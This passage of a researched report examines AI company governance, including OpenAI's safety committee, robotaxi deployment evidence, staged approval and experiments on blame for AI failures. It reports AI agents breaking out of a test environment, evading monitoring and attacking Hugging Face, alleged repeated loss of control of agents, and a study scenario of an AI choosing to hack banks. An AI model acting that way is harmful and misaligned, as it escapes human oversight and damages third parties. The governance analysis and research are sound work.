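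One of the three, Helen Toner, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board could not have overseen safety properly, no matter how much its members knew about AI.

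Her successors disputed this. Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, wrote that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that was already available. The new board also hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which concluded that the previous board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances, and that his conduct had not required dismissal. These accounts can be reconciled, because a board that no longer trusts its chief executive has lost its main source of information, whether or not any product is unsafe.

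People also disagree about why so many employees supported Altman. According to the summary published with *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the company said employees were defending its mission, while former staff pointed to financial incentives and distrust inside the company. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Employees could have had both motives, and we can't tell from their signatures on a letter which mattered more.

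The directors could not make Altman's dismissal last because they gave employees almost no evidence for it and the employees could work elsewhere. More technical knowledge would probably not have helped, since Sutskever knew as much about the models as anyone. Better records of what the board had asked and been told might have enabled the directors to make their case. The directors might also have concluded from those records that a smaller step was enough, such as requiring advance notice of every launch. The committee's power to delay a release is a step of this kind, and it is much easier to use than dismissal because nobody has to choose between the board and the chief executive.

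### What technical directors can add

Directors with technical expertise can ask questions that others wouldn't think of. Suppose managers tell the committee that OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. That might reassure a lay director, but a machine-learning professor would be more likely to ask which models and tests the monitoring covers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had been monitoring many large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. A director who had asked in the spring which activities were monitored could have found this gap. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security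 team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI made it after studying the attack and improving its monitors.

Even a director with technical expertise cannot ask about a test that nobody has mentioned to her, and she cannot read everything herself. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take about 146 days to read at one a minute for eight hours a day. She would need staff or software to find the important ones, and if the managers she oversees control both, her expertise is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

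She may also lack a written standard to apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework sets no safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then rated its Astra model "critical" for cyber attacks without having updated the framework, although it had announced in August that it would. Without a written standard, the committee would have to judge Astra's safeguards case by case, which makes its technical members more important but their judgement harder for others to check.

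Experts can't remove the uncertainty either. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies about 6% a year in the second and third years. He warned that his estimates express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model, so another expert could vote the other way on the same evidence. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that OpenAI wanted more than reassurance, but it isn't the kind of outwardly verifiable result by which he asked the world to judge the company.

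### What the committee knew in July 2026

The committee is best known for its power to stop a release, but OpenAI (2026) described the main model in the July incident as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The committee also oversees model development, so it could have asked about the tests. But if it mostly sees models in a final review before release, it would have had no particular reason to hear about this one.

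OpenAI has published an outline of what the committee did afterwards. When it disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, it said that the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on new controls, which were slowing research. A week later it promised to take the completed review to the committee. It has not said publicly what the committee asked or whether the committee changed anything. The longer account that OpenAI published in August does not mention the committee.

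It is also not public whether the committee heard any warning before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise the significance of this. If so, they are unlikely to have explained the problem to the committee, though someone else might have. Agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, more than six weeks after the late-May sighting, so even a committee that met only once a month would have had a chance to discuss it.

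Toner (2026), writing in *Fortune* a week after OpenAI's disclosure, referred to "an open secret among AI developers" about incidents of this kind. If there was such a secret, engineers were telling each other things that could have been useful to a board but were unlikely to appear in board papers. A committee could hear more of this by talking to junior staff without their managers present.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules for raising the alarm, which are meant to make clearer when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is rightly faster than a board could act. But OpenAI's description of the rules gives no deadline, such as Boeing's 24 hours, for telling the committee about an incident.

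### Disputes over safety staff

A committee without its own staff relies heavily on the company's safety teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

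Part of the disagreement may be about the word "disbanded". In both accounts, senior staff handle separate risks, and Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. For the committee, it matters more whether anyone is still responsible for all the risks together. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. If Jain now has responsibility for all the risks, the committee has lost little. But if she mostly passes on separate reports, the committee could miss a danger that involves two risks at once, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to interfere with its own training.

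At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

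Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details. The dismissals may have been justified, since a company that holds dangerous models must be strict about secrets, but they could still discourage staff from raising concerns. The three wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and an engineer who has seen this happen may hesitate to tell an outside assessor or a director about a failed test. The committee could ask to see the evidence and interview the three itself. It could also give staff a confidential way to reach Kolter or Christiano directly.

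### Outside assessors, the White House accord and the law

In September 2026, Altman pledged to give outside assessors the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. They can access unreleased models, source code, training data and researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

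The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four evaluators good choices but agrees that the pledge has not been met. Apollo, one of the four, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These limits may be reasonable for a public report, but there is much less reason for them in a report to the committee, whose members have to keep the company's secrets. Six people working inside OpenAI for four months could learn far more than a part-time director, so the committee should ask for their full findings before OpenAI removes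 anything.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed this accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a suitable committee, so the accord probably changes more at companies without one, although some of them might give the job to their existing audit committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

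From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require audits, so a company could not lawfully skip one the way it could quietly drop a voluntary assessment that was becoming awkward. Reporting rules alone may reveal little. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* judged that state laws, including SB 315, were unlikely to compel answers about the July incident, which probably fell below their reporting thresholds. Even a reportable incident requires little more than a summary. An auditor who looked at incidents below those thresholds could therefore tell a board things that regulators would not learn.

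On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to oversee the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, a spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that the company has published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. If the figure in the complaint is right, an obvious question for the court is how many of those incidents the committee had heard about, and when.

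The complaint also quotes Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, but it doesn't name him and attributes the words to current and former OpenAI employees. He had published the warning when he joined the board, two months before the state used it against the company. Other technical directors may decide not to share such opinions, or at least not to put them in writing.

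## Does resistance to a new system make an organisation safer?

OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, but outsiders cannot tell whether either delay prevented harm. Driverless taxis offer better evidence, because their operators must report crashes and several cities have publicly resisted them.

### Refusing, waiting, limiting and pretending

Suppose a board is wary of letting an AI agent pay suppliers' invoices. If the board refuses, the company avoids the agent's mistakes but learns nothing about them, and its clerks go on making their usual mistakes. Delaying until specified evidence arrives gives the company the same protection for now and gives the board a reason to change its mind later. Telling the proposers to "come back when it's safer" doesn't specify any evidence, so nobody could tell when the condition had been met.

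The board could also approve the agent with limits, such as a cap on each payment. The company would still suffer some of the agent's failures, but they would be smaller. Or the board could approve the agent in name but keep the old procedure, so that the agent processes every invoice and the clerks ignore its output and redo the work. This costs more than either procedure alone and prevents few mistakes. It may also do harm if directors later hear that the agent has "run for a year without a problem" and dismiss the clerks.

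### San Francisco's objections

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses robotaxis to drive and the Public Utilities Commission licenses them to carry passengers. In May 2023, the commission published proposals to let Cruise and Waymo run commercial services throughout San Francisco at all hours, with no limit on the number of cars. General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

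Three city agencies objected, including the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA). They calculated in SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023) that Cruise had a rate of 506 injury crashes per 100 million miles, about 6.3 times the national average. SFMTA's companion filing, *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023), put Waymo's rate at 1.3 times the average. But these rates were based on only four injury crashes for Cruise and two for Waymo, so Cruise's true rate could have been anywhere from about 1.7 to 16 times the average, and Waymo's from a sixth of the average to nearly five times.

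The national average was also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, where crashes are rarer per mile. Waymo's later benchmark for human drivers on San Francisco streets is 671 injury crashes per 100 million miles, including an estimate of those missing from police records. By that standard, Cruise's 506 looks ordinary, and Waymo's 104 is unlikely to be due to luck. The comparison is rough because a safety driver sat in the car for nearly half of Cruise's miles, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where it drives most. Still, the city's own crash counts appear to support Waymo when compared with a local benchmark.

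The city had better evidence in reports from firefighters, other employees and the public. In January 2023, a firefighter had to smash a Cruise car's window to stop it at the scene of a fire. In March, two Cruise cars drove through the tape around a closed road, and one got caught in fallen power lines. One Waymo car stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. Reports about Cruise rose from about 14 a month in late 2022 to 38 a month in early 2023, and reports about Waymo rose from five in January to 30 in April. The cars were probably also driving more, which could explain some of the rise, and the city acknowledged that it lacked systematic data. But most of these events don't appear in crash statistics, so the city could be right about the danger to its fire crews even if it was wrong about crash rates.

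San Francisco asked for limits on hours, area and fleet size rather than a ban, and wanted the commission to relax them as better data came in. The city admitted that it could not effectively compare the two companies' overall performance, and it asked for limits on Waymo partly to keep competition fair, which is not a safety reason. In August 2023, the commission approved both services without these limits. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, complained in a statement from the City of San Francisco that the decision let the industry expand "without solving any of the underlying problems".

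### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, and she suffered serious injuries.

Cruise staff met regulators and other officials the next day and tried to show them a 45-second video that included the dragging. In three meetings, internet problems kept the officials from seeing it properly. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the Cruise employees stayed silent about what the officials had missed. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits before the end of the month.

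Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the firm found that nobody had intentionally deceived the regulators, and it blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" mentality. In extracts published by Luu, the firm also said that Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, the finding that nobody meant to deceive the regulators deserves more scepticism than the criticism of Cruise's leaders.

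The city had argued that the commission should set reporting rules and minimum standards before approving anything, but it had not predicted such a crash. Its proposed limits might not have prevented the crash, because they would have applied to the commission's permits, and about 84% of the Cruise mileage that the city counted came under separate DMV permits. The city had good reason to doubt Cruise, but the crash is only modest evidence that the city's remedy would have worked. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so we will never have a long Cruise record to compare with Waymo's.

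### Waymo's record since then

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety page reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. That is about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and three fatal or serious-injury crashes instead of 58. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts, but these counts imply 95% intervals of roughly 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the serious ones, which account for chance variation but not for errors in the human benchmark.

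Waymo takes its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that assumption, the reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a city might reasonably ask how Waymo compares with a sober taxi driver in a new car.

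Insurance claims provide part of the answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. It found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for people driving the latest generation of vehicles. Waymo also published the peer-reviewed work behind its method. In that work, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations, which protects against invented numbers but less so against the choice of a benchmark that favours Waymo.

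Another approach is to compare the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this, allowing for uncertainty about which crashes the police would have recorded. This method can point to particular weaknesses, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall. In Waymo's own figures, rear-end collisions make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. Waymo still has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers. But SFMTA cited a federal finding that automated cars seem to have provoked many rear-end collisions by stopping suddenly and unnecessarily, so being hit from behind doesn't always mean the other driver was to blame.

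The most serious criticism of Waymo's crash figures is that they leave out other harm, such as a patient's death after a robotaxi delays an ambulance. In July 2026, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to robotaxi companies about a "clear pattern" of cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and fire engines. According to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026), he denied that these were rare "edge cases" and demanded that the companies propose solutions by the end of the month. Waymo also had to recall almost 3,900 robotaxis after they repeatedly entered closed construction zones, as BGR's *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* reports. San Francisco had complained about both problems three years earlier.

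Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. By the 3/n rule, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would only rule out rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly below the US average of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024.

Still, restricting a good operator because another is bad can also get people hurt. Waymo's cars in San Francisco have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 6.71. If those figures are roughly right, and the city's limits had replaced ten million miles of Waymo driving with human driving, we would expect about 60 more injury crashes. If half of the passengers' trips would otherwise have been on foot, by bus or not at all, the number falls to about 27. That assumption is reasonable, since the SFMTA cites research that puts such trips at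 around half of ride-hailing. The commission could not have known these figures in 2023, and Waymo's cars may have improved since then.

### Resistance in 2026

Safety is only one reason for more recent resistance. In January 2026, the board of San Diego's public transport authority voted 12–1 to oppose Waymo's expansion without local regulation. The member who proposed opposing it objected to malfunctions but also to replacing drivers "just to boost profits", according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). The state approved the service anyway. After it launched in September, the city council could only pass a resolution asking for local control and other safeguards, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her support for legalising robotaxis across the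 state. In BGR's view, the main reason for keeping Waymo out of New York City is to protect local workers.

On 1 October 2026, the Minneapolis council voted 7–6 to require a licensed driver in every robotaxi, with immediate access to the steering and brakes. One supporter, Robin Wonsley, said the policy was meant to protect workers, while an opponent, Elizabeth Shaffer, objected that the council had not waited for a full research report, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rule as a "back door ban", according to CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, and the council failed to override him, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026).

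The council could have made a better safety argument, which is that none of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow, so the figures are weak evidence about January in Minneapolis. It could have required a driver until Waymo had completed a winter there with its crash rate below an agreed limit, although a driver with little to do may not stay alert. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim for elected councillors, but there would be no reason to end a rule designed to protect jobs when the cars turn out to be safe, so the council shouldn't count it as a safety measure.

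### How much delay costs

If the clerks fail on 0.2% of invoices and the invoice agent's true failure rate is 0.05%, delaying the agent causes 15 additional failures for every 10,000 invoices. Directors will probably never hear about these, because when a clerk gets an invoice wrong, nobody reports that the agent would have paid it correctly.

The board doesn't know the agent's true failure rate. Suppose the directors think there is an 80% chance that it is 0.05% and a 20% chance that it is 0.6%, the highest rate consistent with a trial of 500 invoices that had no failures. The company pays 10,000 invoices a year, and testing the agent on a quarter of them would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

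| What the board does | Failures in a year if the agent is good | Failures if the agent is bad | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses for the year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Approves and never reconsiders | 5 | 60 | 16 |
| Approves, but returns to the clerks after a bad quarter | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Keeps the clerks for a quarter, tests the agent alongside them, then chooses the better | 9 | 20 | 11 |

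Refusing for the year is the worst choice on average, even though the agent might be three times as bad as the clerks. Approving now and waiting for a quarter are almost equally good if the company checks the results and acts on them. If each of the agent's failures did twice as much damage as a clerk's, the parallel test would be the best choice, with a weighted average of 14 against 17. The board therefore gains more from learning the failure rate than from choosing between approving now and waiting.

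Waymo defends early deployment by citing a model from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which releasing slightly safer cars prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is plausible if the cars keep improving and the public keeps accepting them. After Cruise handled one crash badly, it lost the permits it needed to run its cars, so they could no longer prevent accidents.

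### Rare and shared failures

Defenders of waiting can reply that these calculations treat every failure as separate and repairable. Every copy of an agent has the same weaknesses, whereas clerks make different mistakes on different days. The SFMTA observed that one might count a Cruise car's error 200 times, because 199 other cars would have done the same thing.

Suppose a thief might find a way to make the invoice agent misdirect a whole week's payments, about 200 of them. The agent otherwise prevents 15 failures a year, so if all failures count equally, it is still the better choice as long as the chance of such a theft is below 7.5% a year. But the company would need about 40 years without a theft to establish from experience alone that the chance is that low. If a theft of this size would bankrupt the company, the directors should want the risk to be far below 7.5% a year, because the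 company would not survive to benefit from the other failures the agent prevents.

This is a good argument for caution, but it supports delay only if the delay reduces the risk. Processing ordinary invoices for another six months would reveal little about an attack that nobody has tried. A staged attack on a test copy would reveal more, and a daily payment cap would limit the loss from a real one. Prior testing is more valuable for cars than for invoices because no cap or refund can reverse an injury. But human drivers also continue to cause irreversible injuries while the city waits.

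### When staff use AI anyway

A ban may also fail to keep AI out of the organisation, because staff may use AI tools it has not authorised, which is often called shadow AI. A clerk whose company has refused the invoice agent might paste suppliers' emails into a chatbot on her phone, or run an agent under her own login, which would give it all her permissions without anyone having reviewed them.

Most figures on unapproved use come from polls, often by companies that sell software to detect it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) instead measured how people behaved when Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in spring 2023. Using internet data, they found that the ban increased the use of tools for bypassing censorship, and that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for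 sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The effect on output is uncertain, since their later paper found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT.

This is fairly good evidence that a ban causes some people to look for a way around it. But it concerns a whole country, whereas an employer can monitor its own network and dismiss people. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) provides workplace evidence from a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI could affect. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where employers did not. Not encouraging a tool is much milder than banning it, and workers who like chatbots may choose employers who encourage them. Still, the results suggest that a lack of encouragement is associated with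 less use, though many workers use chatbots anyway.

Neither study shows that an employer's ban increases unapproved use among its own staff. Sometimes the use comes before the ban, as at Samsung, which banned generative AI tools in May 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT. A company with many offices could test whether a ban has this effect by approving a tool in randomly chosen offices first and comparing network records, although those records would miss use on personal phones.

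Banning a tool can reduce the number of people who use it and still increase the total risk. If an unapproved user is three times as likely to leak data as an approved one, the ban must cut the number of users by more than two-thirds to reduce the risk of leaks. A company with good reasons to refuse one tool could therefore offer a safer one at the same time, so that employees are less tempted to use the banned tool anyway.

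### Approving in stages

A board can approve a system in stages instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Before the first stage, it writes down what result would justify moving to the next. It then compares the new system with the established procedure, lets the new system's mistakes affect only a small part of the work, and keeps the option of returning to the old procedure. Without criteria set in advance, enthusiasts can interpret almost any result as a success, and nervous directors can always ask for more testing.

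*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported breast-cancer screening with the established procedure. The researchers randomly divided about 80,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, software rated each scan's risk, and one radiologist read each scan except those with the highest ratings, which two radiologists read. The researchers had decided in advance to count the trial as safe only if the AI group had more than three detected cancers per 1,000 women. It had 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group, with the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings.

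Detecting more cancers could partly mean finding harmless ones, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. The final results, published in 2026, were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 35% fewer to 18% more in the AI group, just inside the limit of 20% more set beforehand. This is much stronger evidence than most boards will see about an AI system. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test whether the software could work alone. The final results also came almost five years after the first women enrolled.

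California also issued robotaxi permits in stages. Cruise had tested cars with safety drivers, then without them, and then carried paying passengers for limited hours. But the commission's staff judged the last expansion mainly by whether Cruise's safety plan was complete and reasonable, and the commission called the company's record "good" without saying what would have made it bad. The state was able to reverse the expansion, and did so within weeks of the crash. It could have acted sooner if Cruise had told regulators plainly what the company's video showed.

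Small stages also produce less evidence. If the invoice agent has a true error rate of 0.6% but handles only 250 invoices in its first quarter, there is about a 22% chance that it makes no mistakes in that time. The company could collect more evidence by running the agent alongside the clerks on the other 2,250 invoices. Even then, each stage tests a system only under the conditions that stage allows. Of the Cruise incidents that San Francisco recorded with a time, 62% happened between 7 p.m. and midnight, and the city couldn't tell whether darkness, passengers or more driving explained this. It therefore had little evidence about how the cars would perform in the morning rush hour.

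## Whom do people blame when an automated system fails?

Approving a system in stages limits the harm it can do, but directors may still fear being blamed for the rest. In the earlier invoice example, they rejected a safer agent because they expected five times as much blame for each of its failures as for a clerk's. Experiments give little reason to expect a ratio that high. But most of them measure blame for drivers, users and software companies, and hardly any for the people who approved the system, so they are only indirect evidence about directors.

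### Cause, blame, liability and trust

Researchers often measure only one of cause, blame, liability and trust, and a result for one may not hold for the others. Suppose the refund agent sends £60 to a thief. The agent caused the loss, because the company would still have the money if the agent hadn't paid. A colleague might blame the head of customer service, who proposed the agent without asking how it would handle a lie. The company bears the loss, since nobody can sue an agent. A shopper who reads about the theft may stop trusting any company's refund agent.

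*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment in which 300 people read about a legal decision where an AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and those of the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Trust in the AI also rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.7. So people can hold a system more responsible without trusting it less, at least when they are judging a decision in general.

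### The nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that people can take the blame for an automated system's failure even when they had little control over the system. She called such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the people inside. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology, and of whoever built it, at their expense.

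Her cases include the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber test car, according to *This morning's Observer column*, a newspaper piece about her work. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. In 2009, ice blocked the Air France aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. In 2018, Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

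The law can make people more likely to blame the human operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that American pilots are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it. But Elish chose her cases because they illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The people in them were not always blameless. Police said Uber's driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

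Awad, Levine and colleagues reported experiments in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), and a journal published them in 2020. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. One drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made a mistake. In some versions, the driver was steering correctly and the other wrongly took over. Participants mostly blamed whichever had made the mistake, and blamed humans and machines about equally.

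In other versions, both the human and the machine were at fault, because whichever was driving made a mistake and the other failed to step in. The human's blame score was about 17 points higher than the machine's in a study of 786 people, and 13 points higher in another analysis of 382 people. The machine also received less blame when a human was involved. It scored about 60 when it drove and a human failed to step in, while a fully autonomous car scored 76 for the same accident.

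This gap did not appear in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Awad and colleagues also combined ratings of the car with ratings of its manufacturer, and ratings of blame with ratings of causation, so we can't tell whether the manufacturer escaped blame or only the car did. The human in their story had a real chance to prevent the accident, whereas Elish wrote about people who had little control.

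A closer test of Elish's idea would vary how much control the person had. Researchers could describe a reviewer who must approve all of the refund agent's decisions, and tell half the participants that she has 33 seconds for each and the other half that she has three minutes. If both groups blamed her equally for missing a fraud, she would be a moral crumple zone. That result would partly support Ben Green's argument that human sign-off shifts responsibility to the employee who approves a system's output.

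### When an agent chooses the means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about money stolen by hacking bank accounts. The experiments varied whether a person or an AI gave the instruction, and which of them decided to hack. Participants in Britain and the United States rated the person and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. The results below come from two of the experiments, each with about 160 participants.

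| What happened | Blame on the AI | Blame on the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to hack banks, and it did | 47 | 87 |
| The person told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack banks | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI told the person to hack banks, and the person did | 57 | 87 |
| The AI told the person to make money, and the person chose to hack banks | about 25 | 94 |

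Participants blamed the AI more than the person once the AI had chosen the crime. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. But they still held people to a higher standard, giving 94 points of blame to a person who decided to hack banks and 74 to an AI that made the same decision. Separating blame from causation matters because participants rated the AI that merely followed orders 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame.

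In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of safety tests or failed to run them. Participants then blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. When the developer had skipped the tests, participants judged the developer and the AI to be about equal causes of the loss.

Another experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame on the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently. The two figures come from different experiments, so part of the fall may reflect differences between the groups recruited. Still, the result suggests that a company might reduce the blame on its managers just by describing its software in more detail.

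A manager who tells the refund agent to "clear the backlog" is in a similar position to the user who asked for money, so she might expect moderate blame if the agent clears it by paying everyone. The comparison is loose, though, because overpaying customers is much less shocking than robbing a bank, and she is paid to supervise the agent.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

A court cannot make an AI pay, so a jury has to divide the fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame that jurors would have given the AI. They taught 199 Americans what legal fault means and gave each person two cases from a set of four, which included one where an AI agent deleted a business's data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and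 the AI. They then learned that an AI can't bear legal fault, and divided the fault again.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them gave 65% of the fault to the data-deleting agent but no separate share to the company, because the company hadn't been directly involved in the deletion.

In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants each initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The first later moved the AI's 15% to the company. The second raised everyone else's share roughly in proportion, leaving the victim with 12%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%. In many American states, a victim's compensation falls by their own share of the fault. On a loss of $100,000, compensation would therefore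 fall by $25,000 under the third participant's revised answer, compared with $10,000 under the first's.

Of the 389 verdicts, 97 had blamed the AI. If the company ought to take on all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee's, then some of that fault went to the wrong party in 73% of those 97 verdicts, or about 18% of all 389. If it is enough to raise everyone's share in proportion, the figures are 27% and about 7%. The experiment can't settle which standard is more appropriate, because that is a legal and moral question.

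The experiment had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. Real jurors also deliberate together and never see the AI on the list. But the experiment shows that blaming a machine can hurt the victim if the law then requires people to put that blame elsewhere.

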